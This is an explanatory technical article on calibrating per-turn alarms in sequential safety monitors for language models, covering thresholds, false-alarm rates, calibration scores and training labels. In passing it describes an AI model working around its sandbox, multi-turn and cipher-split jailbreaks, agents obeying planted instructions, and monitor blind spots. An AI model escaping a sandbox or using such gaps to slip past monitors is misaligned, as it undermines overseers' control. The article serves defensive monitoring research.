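# Calibrating per-turn alarms in sequential safety monitors for language models

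## What does a per-turn safety monitor do, and what can be calibrated in it?

A sequential safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model and scores the danger in a conversation, a long response or an agent's run after each step. (An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps.) The monitor raises an alarm once the score reaches a set limit. Many guardrails judge only finished text, as Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues point out in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). A sequential monitor can interrupt earlier, but it has to decide at every step from partial evidence.

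Developers already run such monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that reviews an agent's whole run so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI added it after a long-running model worked around its sandbox during internal use, and has since been tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

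### One conversation, turn by turn

An *episode* is one complete conversation, response or agent run. It consists of *turns*, and the monitor gives a score after each one. Depending on the system, a turn may be a message, an agent's action, a reasoning step or a single token. The *prefix* at turn t is everything up to and including that turn. The score after turn t is s_t, with higher values meaning more danger. T is the number of turns, and λ is the threshold.

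In an invented ten-turn conversation, where each turn is a user's message and the assistant's reply, the user claims to be writing a crime novel and ends up with a working phishing email. The email poses as a message from a bank to trick people into giving up their passwords.

| Turn | What happens | s_t | Harm so far? | Harm by the end? | Harm at the next turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for help with a novel about bank fraud | 0.02 | no | yes | no |
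| 2 | Sketches the main character | 0.03 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | Asks how fraud investigators work | 0.06 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | Asks for a scene in a call centre | 0.04 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | Asks why people believe fake bank emails | 0.15 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | Asks for the character's email, gets a vague summary | 0.34 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | Names a real bank, gets general remarks on its style | 0.58 | no | yes | yes |
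| 8 | Drops the novel, gets a ready-to-send phishing email | 0.86 | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | Gets the same email in Spanish | 0.93 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | Says thank you | 0.90 | yes | yes | – |

With λ = 0.5, the first six scores are below the threshold, the seventh crosses it, and the alarm goes off at turn 7. Formally, the alarm time is the smallest t for which s_t ≥ λ. The alarm stands even if the score later falls, so an episode raises an alarm if and only if its highest score reaches λ. Schirmer and colleagues study this rule, with one fixed threshold for all turns, but on a reversed scale where low scores mean danger.

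The response to an alarm is a separate choice. Schirmer and colleagues mention halting the generation, calling in a stronger verifier and asking a human to review. If the monitor halts the conversation at turn 7, the model never writes the phishing email, and nobody learns whether the alarm was right. Researchers therefore usually test monitors on recorded episodes, which run to the end whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

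The score can come from several kinds of model. A safeguard classifier is a language model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Schirmer and colleagues feed one of these, Llama Guard, the conversation so far and use the probability it assigns to its verdict as the score. A judge model is a general-purpose language model with written instructions on what to flag. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that runs on activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing text. A process reward model estimates the probability that a step in a chain of reasoning is correct, so it detects wrong answers rather than harm.

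A monitor can also use the probabilities that the generating model assigns to its own words, which takes almost no extra computation. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems. At a false-alarm level near 30%, these probabilities caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a process reward model caught more than 90%.

### Three targets for the same score

The last three columns of the table give the correct scores for three different targets, and a monitor that is perfect for one target is wrong for the others. A monitor for harm that *has already occurred* should stay near 0 through turn 7 and jump at turn 8, so however accurate it is, it can never warn before the harm happens. A monitor for harm *at the next turn* should stay low until turn 7 and fall again at turn 9, since a thank-you note follows. A monitor for harm *by the end* of the episode should not fall at turn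 9.

With the end-of-episode target, q_1 is the probability that the conversation ends in harm, given only its first turn. Its correct value is the share of conversations with a similar opening that end in harm. This user opens by asking for help with a novel, just as hundreds of real novelists do, so q_1 may be one in several hundred. A monitor that gave 0.99 after turn 1 would therefore be wrong, even though the whole episode is labelled "harmful".

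In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for software agents that estimates the probability that a run will end in failure within the next H steps. Setting H = 3 covers the next three steps, and H = ∞ covers eventual failure. Failure here means a failed task, not harm. Larger values of H consistently brought earlier alarms but did not always catch more failed runs. They attribute this to noisier training targets, because a larger H also counts prefixes far from the failure as dangerous.

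For failures that begin at a known token, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories: judging the finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning of a failure in the 256 tokens before it starts. Its case study is repetitive text, where a model gets stuck in a loop and never recovers. All the probes separated looping from healthy responses about equally well, but they differed widely in how much they flagged before the loop began.

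A monitor that judges each turn on its own can raise its alarm too late to serve as a warning. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five such guardrails against multi-turn jailbreaks, conversations in which a user leads a model step by step into answering a request it should refuse. The alarms came on average 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the model had first complied. The paper proposes a rival method, and its comparison is a bit unfair to the guardrails, which were judging individual turns rather than predicting later compliance. But anyone who installs one for early warning should expect similar delays.

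### Two senses of calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field, and a monitor can have either property without the other.

Probability calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all prefixes to which a monitor gives q_t near 0.3, about 30% should belong to episodes that end in harm. Threshold calibration is the choice of λ on held-out labelled episodes, the *calibration set*, so that some error rate stays within a budget α. De Negri and colleagues do this most simply, by taking the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of healthy validation responses trigger an alarm. With 200 harmless episodes and α = 5%, at most ten may trigger an alarm. More careful procedures also correct for the limited size of the calibration set.

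Squaring every score in the table shows that these are separate. The seventh score becomes 0.34 and the sixth 0.12. A threshold of 0.25 now raises the alarm at turn 7, as 0.5 did before, and alarms in every other episode also come at the same turns, so squaring makes no difference to threshold calibration. But if the old scores were accurate probabilities, the new ones are badly wrong. Conversely, a monitor could give every prefix the *base rate* π, the share of all episodes that are harmful. Its probabilities would match the frequencies perfectly, but its scores would not distinguish one conversation from another.

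Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same separation in data on whether agents complete their tasks. Recalibrating the probabilities could substantially change a proper score, which a forecaster can optimise only by giving honest probabilities, while barely changing measures of ranking.

Even when the probability is correct, someone still has to choose the alarm threshold. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives the example of a household agent that is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the required minimum of 0.9, so the monitor intervenes. In terms of risk, q_t is 0.14, above the threshold λ of 0.1. If the probability is correct, 86 of 100 such alarms interrupt runs that would have ended safely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful an interruption is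 compared with a fire.

Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, forecast whether a conversation will derail into personal attacks and use a separate mechanism to decide when to trigger an alarm. They argue that a high estimate alone is a poor reason to trigger one, because conversations can recover. In their tests, separating the decision from the estimate substantially reduced false positives with no loss of forecasting accuracy.

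Good ranking does not imply either kind of calibration. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used monitors to predict whether an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction would follow it. One activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. The sample is small, and below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but missing every case is hard to attribute to chance.

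### Why a turn-level error rate misleads

A 5% limit on false alarms could apply to turns or to episodes. The *turn false-alarm rate* is the share of single turns in harmless episodes that cross the threshold. The *episode false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless episodes that raise at least one alarm. The episode rate better reflects what users and reviewers experience, because one crossing is enough to stop a conversation.

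Suppose each turn of a harmless episode crosses the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. A turn stays silent with probability 1−p, and all n turns stay silent with probability (1−p)^n. The episode false-alarm rate is therefore 1−(1−p)^n. Gao works this out for p = 5%:

| Turns in the episode | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode false-alarm rate | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

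Real turns are not independent, since each prefix contains the one before it. Gao notes that without assuming independence, the episode false-alarm rate can lie anywhere between the per-turn rate p and min(1, np), where n is the number of turns. It equals p if the false alarms always fall in the same episodes, which then cross the threshold at every turn, and np if no episode has more than one. If high scores tend to cluster within a conversation, as one would expect, assuming independence overestimates the episode rate. Calculating by how much requires knowing how the crossings group into episodes, which can't be learned from the per-turn rate or from more turn-level test data.

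A 5% false-alarm budget for an episode of ten independent turns allows each turn a false-alarm rate of about 0.51%. The bound np ≤ α gives 0.5% and does not require the turns to be independent. Alternatively, one can set the threshold λ directly on the highest score of each harmless calibration episode, which accounts for the grouping of turns into episodes without a per-turn allowance.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, chose thresholds for two detectors on complete prompts, then applied them at every turn of multi-turn conversations. Some of these conversations hid a harmful request in a cipher and spread it over several messages. The detector that was more accurate on complete prompts flagged 100% of the harmless conversations. The other flagged 51% when it saw each message alone and 22% when it saw the user's messages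 so far. Compounding across turns is probably only part of the cause. An unfinished conversation also looks different from a complete prompt, so the thresholds may have been wrong from the first turn.

False alarms also add up over long agent runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge model that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for its fast first stage alone. If such errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions would still have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives would be a serious problem on long tasks if each one ended the session, so a block only sends the agent back to look for another approach.

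According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the user must approve actions by hand only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. One corporate customer sees at least one block in about 10% of sessions. This rate is rightly measured over whole sessions, but it doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### Detection, delay and lead time

The *detection rate*, which statisticians call power, is the share of harmful episodes that ever raise an alarm. In an invented test set of 1,000 episodes that includes the phishing conversation, 100 are harmful, so π = 10%. If 80 of the 100 raise an alarm, the detection rate is 80%, and if 45 of the 900 harmless ones do, the episode false-alarm rate is 5%. Of the 125 alarms, 64% are correct. With the same two rates and π = 1%, only about 8 alarms in 58 would be correct, so a reviewer can't work out from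 these rates alone how much of the queue will be worth reading.

The *onset* is the turn at which the harm begins, here turn 8. Yan and colleagues define it as the first reply that at least two of three independent classifiers label harmful. *Lead time* is the number of turns from the alarm to a later point. With λ = 0.5, the alarm comes at turn 7, which gives a lead of one turn before the onset and three before the end. *Detection delay* is the number of turns from the onset to the alarm. With λ = 0.92, the alarm comes at turn 9, one turn after the onset, so the delay is 1, or equivalently the lead is −1.

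If nobody has marked an onset, delay has to be measured from the start of the episode. Schirmer and colleagues report it as the fraction of steps that pass before a correct alarm, which is 0.7 for the alarm at turn 7. Huang and colleagues know only whether a run failed, so they measure lead time back from the end of the run, and an alarm with a long lead may still come after the decisive mistake. The monitor's timing within a turn also matters. Yan and colleagues score after the user's message and before the reply, so an alarm with zero lead in their count can still block the harmful answer.

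Averages of lead and delay usually include only the harmful episodes that raised an alarm, so a monitor that catches one easy case very early and misses the rest gets an excellent average. De Negri and colleagues therefore insist on reading the average together with the detection rate. They also compare it with the result for alarms at random positions, because almost any alarm is early when harm starts late. In the phishing conversation, an alarm at a random turn would come before the onset of harm seven times out of ten.

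## How can per-turn probabilities be checked when only whole episodes are labelled?

Most test sets have only one label per episode. The phishing conversation has ten scores, one per turn, but a single label, "harmful", and nobody knows what the correct probability was after turn 2. With many episodes, we can still score all ten forecasts against that label.

Let Y = 1 if the episode ends up harmful and Y = 0 if it doesn't. The ideal forecast after turn t is

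q_t = P(Y = 1 | prefix up to turn t),

and s_t is the probability that the monitor actually gives. Raghu and colleagues offer a concrete reading of q_t. Restart the episode many times from the same prefix, with the same model, tools and environment, and q_t is the share of continuations that end badly. (In their data a bad ending is a failed task, not harm.) The value therefore belongs to a particular setting, and the same text can have a different q_t if another model writes the replies.

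Given the prefix at turn t, the conversation's ending is a single random draw that is harmful with probability q_t. If 100 conversations share a prefix at turn 2 and 30 of them end in harm, 0.3 was the right forecast at that turn for all 100, including the 30 that ended harmfully.

### Scoring each turn against the final label

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Among those 100 conversations, a forecast of 0.3 costs 0.49 in each harmful case and 0.09 in each harmless one, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 looks much better on the 30 harmful conversations but averages 0.57 overall, and a forecast of 0 averages 0.30. In general, the expected cost of giving s when the correct probability is q is

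q(1−q) + (s−q)².

The first term is the error due to chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when s = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, apply the Brier score to each point in an episode separately. With N episodes, the sequential Brier score at turn t is

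BS(t) = (1/N) Σ (s_t − Y)²,

where the sum runs over episodes and Y is always the final label. They show that the forecast with the lowest expected score is the expected final outcome given the prefix, which for a yes-or-no label is q_t. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the value function.

A single episode can do very badly under this score. The ten forecasts for the phishing conversation have an average penalty of 0.51, about twice what a monitor would get by always forecasting 0.5. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the first six turns, when low forecasts were reasonable. The conversations with real novelists offset it in the average across episodes, since each harmless conversation that opens with a forecast of 0.02 has a penalty of only 0.0004 at that turn.

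### Calibration error and the base-rate trap

The Brier score depends both on how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies and on how well they separate harmful from harmless episodes. A *reliability diagram* shows only how well they match the observed frequencies. It groups the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the share of those forecasts whose episodes ended in harm. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts.

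ECE has a serious weakness when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor makes one forecast for each of the 1,000 episodes from before, 100 of them harmful, and always forecasts the base rate, 0.1. Its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. But the monitor can't distinguish harmful episodes from harmless ones, because any threshold flags either every episode or none.

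The table compares it with three other forecasts. The last two come from a monitor that flags 125 episodes, 80 of them harmful, and leaves 875 unflagged, 20 of them harmful.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every episode | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 for every episode | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.64 for the 125, 0.023 for the rest | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 for the 125, 0.01 for the rest | 0.055 | 0.064 |

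The last monitor is overconfident but useful. Its ECE is worse than the constant forecast's, but its Brier score is clearly better. ECE leaves out *resolution*, the extent to which the outcome frequency differs between forecast values. The Brier score equals the calibration error (in squared form) minus resolution plus π(1−π), the score of the constant base-rate forecast. For the third monitor, this is 0 − 0.042 + 0.090 = 0.048.

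A Brier score therefore means little without comparison to π(1−π), the score from always forecasting the base rate π. That score falls from 0.09 when 10% of episodes are harmful to 0.0099 when only 1% are. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues draw this constant forecast as a reference line in their tests of whether robots complete their tasks. Several of the conventionally trained predictors did little or no better than that line, even late in a run.

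Raghu and colleagues prove this weakness with an example in which half of all runs have a 20% chance of success and the other half 80%. A forecaster who knows which runs are which and one who always gives 50% both get an ECE of zero. On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, the constant forecast also had the best trajectory-level ECE of anything they tested. Its score of 0.000 follows from how they built the forecast.

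### Turn by turn, or all turns together

When each episode has several forecasts, one can draw a separate reliability diagram for each turn number or a single diagram that pools all prefixes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as holding separately at every turn, among the episodes that reach that turn. Pooling is a weaker check because errors in opposite directions at different turns can cancel.

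Lin and colleagues show that a pooled ECE can hide large errors at individual steps. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, answered 300 questions in at most six steps each and estimated at every step its chance of getting the final answer right. The pooled ECE was 0.125, but the agent overestimated its chance of failure by 0.166 at the first step and underestimated it by 0.320 at the sixth. A threshold on these scores would raise too many alarms at the start and too few once a run was going badly. Lin and colleagues then corrected the estimates with one curve fitted to all steps together. The pooled ECE fell to 0.028, which is close to perfect, but the worst step with enough data still had an ECE of 0.260.

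Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the figure of 0.320 is rough. The change of sign is better supported, because the agent was more overconfident late than early in all 5,000 resamples of the runs.

Comparing ECE across turns also needs care, because ECE comes out too high in small groups. Observed frequencies there differ from the forecasts by chance, and ECE counts every deviation as positive. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster on the same runs, and its worst step typically had an ECE 2.2 times the pooled value. Four of their five real forecasters were within the range this simulation produced. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap for each turn, which is the average forecast minus the observed frequency. It needs fewer episodes and shows the direction of the error.

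Francis-Meretzki and colleagues align robot episodes of different lengths by the fraction completed, t/T. A live monitor can't do this, because T is unknown until the episode ends. Aligning by t/T can also change whether an agent appears overconfident or underconfident. In Lin and colleagues' data, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of runs, because only long runs have a step that early in relative terms, and long runs mostly failed.

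### Long episodes supply more prefixes

Suppose the 100 harmful episodes last 20 turns each and the 900 harmless ones last 5. The harmful episodes then supply 2,000 of 6,500 prefixes, or 31%, though they are 10% of the episodes.

| Which prefixes | Number | Share from harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 (and each turn up to 5) | 1,000 | 10% |
| Turn 6 (and each turn up to 20) | 100 | 100% |
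| All turns pooled | 6,500 | 31% |

Pooling has changed the base rate to 0.31, so a constant forecast of 0.1, which is right at turn 1, has a pooled ECE of 0.21. A constant forecast of 0.31 has a pooled ECE of zero even though it is wrong at every turn.

Conversation length also predicts the label in this test set, because every conversation that reaches turn 6 is harmful. A program that only counts turns can give a probability of 0.1 up to turn 5 and 1 afterwards. These forecasts are correct for this test set and reach an AUROC of 0.875 over all prefixes. They will be worthless in use, however, if the lengths come from the way someone assembled the data, for instance by combining long staged attacks with short everyday chats. Any monitor should therefore beat a turn counter as well as the constant baseline.

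A baseline that counts turns may use the number of turns so far but not the final length T, which isn't known yet. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A baseline given T ranked the runs better than every forecaster they tried that didn't use it. The baseline given only the current step reached an AUROC of 0.56, and the agent's own estimates reached 0.59. The agent's estimates had a Brier score of 0.251, no better than always predicting 0.5.

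Weighting each prefix by 1/T, so that every episode has a total weight of 1, restores the overall base rate to 10% but distorts the rates at individual turns, because T depends on the label. At turn 1, the harmful episodes contribute 100 × 1/20 = 5 units of weight and the harmless ones 900 × 1/5 = 180, so harm appears to follow in 2.7% of cases. A monitor that correctly gives 0.1 at that turn therefore looks overcautious.

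Weighting by prefix doesn't have this defect. At turn t, we know whether an episode has reached that turn, so q_t is still the best forecast for every prefix in the pool. But a few very long episodes can dominate the average. Lin and colleagues report both weightings, since weighting by prefix describes the average prefix and weighting by episode describes the average episode. Reporting results separately for each turn number, with the number of episodes used, removes the need to choose.

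### Scoring the whole trace

Raghu and colleagues ask for a single number that is best only when every forecast in an episode is correct. Their *Trajectory Proper Score* is a weighted sum,

Σ w_t S(s_t, Y),

where S is any strictly proper score and the weights w_t are positive and fixed in advance. (They orient S so that higher is better.) The proof takes one turn at a time. Given the prefix at turn t, the expected value of S is highest at s_t = q_t, and any other forecast loses something. The total loss is a sum of such losses with positive weights, so it is zero only if the forecast is right at every turn. The turns may depend on one another in any way, because the argument never compares two of them.

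By default, the weights decline steadily from turn to turn because early errors can affect everything afterwards. In a ten-turn episode, the first turn gets a weight of 0.18 and the last gets 0.02.

Another approach is to reduce each run to one number and score only that. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ECE and Brier score from an agent's last, average or lowest confidence. The lowest confidence in success corresponds to the highest risk, which also determines whether an episode raises an alarm. Scoring any of these three numbers is a weaker test of the probabilities than scoring the full trace.

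Raghu and colleagues show why with an episode of two turns. The correct risk is 0.5 at turn 1 and then moves to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. A perfectly honest monitor produces these summaries:

| Summary of the episode | If the risk falls to 0.3 | If the risk rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average forecast | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Highest forecast | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The last forecast is correct, but it can't test early warning because it is the same whatever the monitor gives at turn 1. The average is off by 0.1 in both cases. An overconfident monitor that gave 0.1 or 0.9 at turn 2 would have averages of exactly 0.3 and 0.7, and so a better Brier score than the calibrated monitor. With the highest forecast, a monitor scores better by giving 0 at turn 1, since its maximum is then always the correct final value. This is the worst incentive of the three for a safety monitor,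 because it rewards not warning early in the episode.

The choice of summary also changes which method scores best. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one variant of their agent had the lowest ECE (0.109) when using each episode's last confidence, and another had the lowest ECE (0.093) when using the minimum confidence. A third had the best Brier score when using the last confidence. The variants also act differently, so their success rates may differ, and so may the score a constant forecast would get for each.

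With its default weights, the new score can favour wrong forecasts when episodes differ in length. Raghu and colleagues note in a remark that their theorem assumes a fixed length and fixed weights, but in practice they scale the weights to each run's length. This brings back the problem of weighting by 1/T. In the example with 20-turn and 5-turn episodes, the forecast that scores best at turn 1 is 3.1%, while the correct one is 10%. Weights that depend only on the turn number would avoid this, but they would give longer episodes a larger total weight.

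Proper scores and ranking measures gave very different results on the Tau2-Bench runs. The agent failed in 56% of runs but mostly put its risk of failure at 10%, 5% or 0. A simple correction fitted on held-out runs changed these values to 67%, 66% and 53%. AUROC barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the logarithmic trajectory score improved by 5.67. Much of that improvement comes from the log score's extreme penalty for false certainty. The Brier version of the trajectory score improved from 0.543 to 0.243, but a constant forecast scored 0.247, so even the corrected estimates contained almost no information about which runs would fail.

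### Episodes that were cut off

Some episodes have no final label because a step limit or a budget ended them. Dropping these episodes biases the test towards short and easy cases. Of Raghu and colleagues' 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 163 finished, after about ten steps on average, and 145 reached the 30-step limit.

Their exact solution scores each forecast in a cut-off run against both possible endings, weighting each ending by its probability given the last recorded prefix. Estimating these probabilities requires resuming the run several times and counting how often each ending occurs. They did this for 87 runs on a question-answering benchmark, with up to ten continuations each. About two thirds of the runs succeeded in none of their continuations, but 23% succeeded in more than half.

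The simplest solution is to count every cut-off run as a failure. The best forecast is then the probability of succeeding before the cut-off, rather than the probability of eventual success. On WebShop this raised the average log score from −0.816 to −0.657 without any change in the forecasts, so the two scores measure different things. The opposite shortcut for harm data is to count an unfinished conversation as harmless because nothing bad has happened yet. By the same algebra, the best forecast is then the probability of harm before the cut-off, which underestimates the probability of eventual harm.

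Both solutions assume that the cut-off reveals nothing new about the outcome. A step limit set in advance plausibly meets this condition. The other 192 WebShop runs violate it because they stopped when the agent produced output that the test software couldn't read, which is itself a sign of trouble. Raghu and colleagues exclude these runs, 38% of the total, from their result. A monitor that halts dangerous-looking episodes violates the assumption most directly. Lin and colleagues advise switching off such interventions during evaluation or correcting for the selection they cause.

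### Why turn-level probabilities do not add up to an episode

A guardrail that judges individual turns gives the probability that each turn is harmful. Even when perfectly calibrated, these probabilities do not determine the risk for the episode.

Lin and colleagues use a coin example, which applies directly to harm, to show that correct per-turn probabilities do not determine the probability for a whole episode. In an episode of two turns, each turn is harmful with probability ½, and the monitor correctly gives ½ both times. If the turns are independent, the episode is free of harm with probability ¼, so the risk of at least one harmful turn is ¾. If one coin toss decides both turns, they are harmful together or not at all, and the risk is ½. If the second turn is harmful exactly when the first is not, the risk is 1.

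Multiplication works if each turn's probability of harm is conditional on no earlier turn having been harmful. If h_t is this probability for turn t, the risk for the whole episode is 1 − (1−h_1)(1−h_2)…(1−h_T), whatever the dependence between turns. Estimating h_t is difficult late in an episode because only the episodes that are still free of harm can contribute.

There is little evidence on how strongly real steps depend on one another. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, failures clustered for both models tested, so multiplying the average success rates overstated the runs' risk beyond the first few steps. In chains of unrelated questions, they found only slight clustering, and in only one of four conditions.

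The formula also assumes that one bad turn makes the whole episode bad. That holds if the label means "at least one harmful turn", but not if it means task failure, because an agent can retry a failed step and still complete its task. An episode can also be harmful even though every turn passes, as when a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages in Qiu and Li's jailbreak tests. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues add that a step's uncertainty can be irrelevant to the outcome. For example, a robot moving with an empty hand may be quite uncertain whether to open or close its gripper, though neither choice affects the task.

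### A check that needs no labels

Correct probabilities have no predictable drift. If the risk is 0.3 now, then the average of the possible risks one turn later must also be 0.3:

E[q_{t+1} | prefix up to turn t] = q_t.

If the average later forecast were 0.4, the prefix would already justify a forecast of 0.4. Statisticians call a process a martingale when its expected next value always equals its current value, and Raghu and colleagues note that the correct success probability is a martingale. Individual forecasts can still rise and fall sharply. In their two-turn example, the risk moves by 0.2 each time, but the upward and downward moves average to zero.

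The check takes all prefixes with a score near 0.3 and averages their scores one turn later. That average must also be near 0.3, both overall and within any group identifiable at turn t, such as conversations about banking or those whose score has just jumped. If prefixes scored 0.6 average 0.45 a turn later, at least one of the two sets of scores is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. A classifier that uses only the latest message will usually fail, because its score drops predictably once the user says thank you. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the same link between neighbouring turns to train their predictors.

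The check has to include episodes that end between two turns. In the example with unequal lengths, the correct risk at turn 5 is 0.1 for all 1,000 conversations. At turn 6 it is 1 for the 100 that continue and 0 for the 900 that stopped, so the average is still 0.1. Leaving out the 900 would make the average appear to drift from 0.1 to 1. The monitor therefore has to give one more score once it is clear that an episode is over. Interventions also distort the check, because an alarm that halts or redirects a conversation changes what would have come next.

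The absence of drift also limits how much the scores can swing. Unpredictable changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the total change. If the score starts at the base rate π, the squared changes over an episode can total at most π(1−π) on average, or 0.09 for π = 10%. If a monitor's score moves up or down by 0.2 at each of 20 turns, its squared changes total 0.8, about nine times the limit, so most of its movement must be noise.

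Passing the drift check is weak evidence by itself that the probabilities are correct, because a constant forecast never drifts, whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. The check can find inconsistent scores in unlabelled traffic, but labelled episodes are needed to tell whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

### Counting episodes, not turns

All prefixes of an episode share one label, so a ten-turn episode provides only one independent outcome. Suppose a monitor gives scores near 0.3 at every turn of 100 ten-turn episodes, and 30 of those episodes end in harm. Treating the 1,000 prefixes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% ± 3 points. The correct interval, based on 100 independent outcomes, is about 30% ± 9 points.

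The usual way to get such an interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. It has to draw whole episodes. The same rule applies when splitting data into one part for fitting a correction and another for testing it, as Raghu and colleagues do, because otherwise the correction would be tested on episodes whose labels were used to fit it.

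If the evaluation includes a fitted correction, each bootstrap round must also refit it. Lin and colleagues found that refitting mattered more than whether they resampled runs or steps, since their runs averaged only 3.2 steps. Their corrected forecasts had a pooled ECE of 0.028, with an interval of 0.018 to 0.076 without refitting and 0.017 to 0.133 with it.

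## How are monitors trained or corrected to give accurate per-turn probabilities?

Since nobody knows the correct q_t, a monitor has to learn it from a substitute. The easiest substitute to obtain is the episode's final label.

### Copying the final label to every prefix

Every prefix of a harmful episode gets the label 1, and every prefix of a harmless one gets 0. The monitor then trains on all of them with a proper loss, usually the negative log score:

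−[Y log s_t + (1−Y) log(1−s_t)].

The phishing conversation supplies ten training examples labelled 1, and one of them is the innocent request for help with a novel.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object in *Predict, Don't React* that giving every prefix the label of its full response marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response. The objection is only partly right, since the forecast with the lowest loss after "The" is still the share of training responses starting with "The" that are harmful. After a few dozen words, however, almost every prefix is unique and has a single label, which a large model can memorise instead of averaging over similar prefixes.

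The mix of training episodes also affects the scale of the scores. Developers often train on a far higher share of harmful episodes than real traffic contains. If harmful prefixes look the same in training as in real traffic, and harmless ones do too, developers can correct a score s by multiplying its odds, s/(1−s), by the ratio of the real odds of harm to the training odds. With 50% harmful episodes in training and 1% in use, that ratio is 1/99, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.083.

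*From Judgment to Interference* notes that moderators trained on complete outputs perform worse when judging incomplete ones.

According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on copied labels. It generates the training data from a written constitution of allowed and forbidden content. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has a value head, an extra layer that outputs a number instead of a written verdict. According to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), the classifier scores the reply token by token and halts it at the first score above the threshold. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference compute by 23.7%.

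*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also trains a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, with soft labels in place of 0 and 1. A fine-tuned classifier gives a probability for the whole exchange, and the probe learns from that. Training uses a window of 16 tokens. In evaluation, an exponentially weighted moving average smooths the scores:

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1−β) s_t,

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the past.

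Smoothing suppresses isolated spikes but delays alarms. With β = 0.5 and m_1 = s_1, the phishing conversation has a smoothed score of 0.40 at turn 7 and 0.63 at turn 8. A threshold of 0.5 therefore raises the alarm at turn 8, when the model has already written the email. If the raw scores were correct probabilities, smoothing could only make them worse, because the latest score would already account for the whole prefix.

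For its comparisons, the 2026 paper sets each classifier's threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both this figure and the 0.38 points from 2025 concern threshold calibration and don't measure whether the probabilities are accurate.

If annotators mark where unsafe content begins, every prefix can have its own label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses the first character of the earliest unsafe passage as the onset and labels each prefix by whether the response is unsafe so far. This removes the noise from copying one label to every prefix, but it changes the target to harm that has already occurred, so the monitor can't warn in advance.

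### Sampling continuations from a prefix

Restarting an episode many times from the same prefix, as in the earlier definition of q_t, can also supply training labels. *ProbGuard*, a 2026 guardrail that shares only its name with the household-agent monitor discussed earlier, does this for the first few tokens of a response, treating each token as a turn. For each prefix, it samples 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens, has a judge model assess each one, and uses the average verdict as the label. The guardrail then learns to predict this average using the log loss above, with the average in place of Y.

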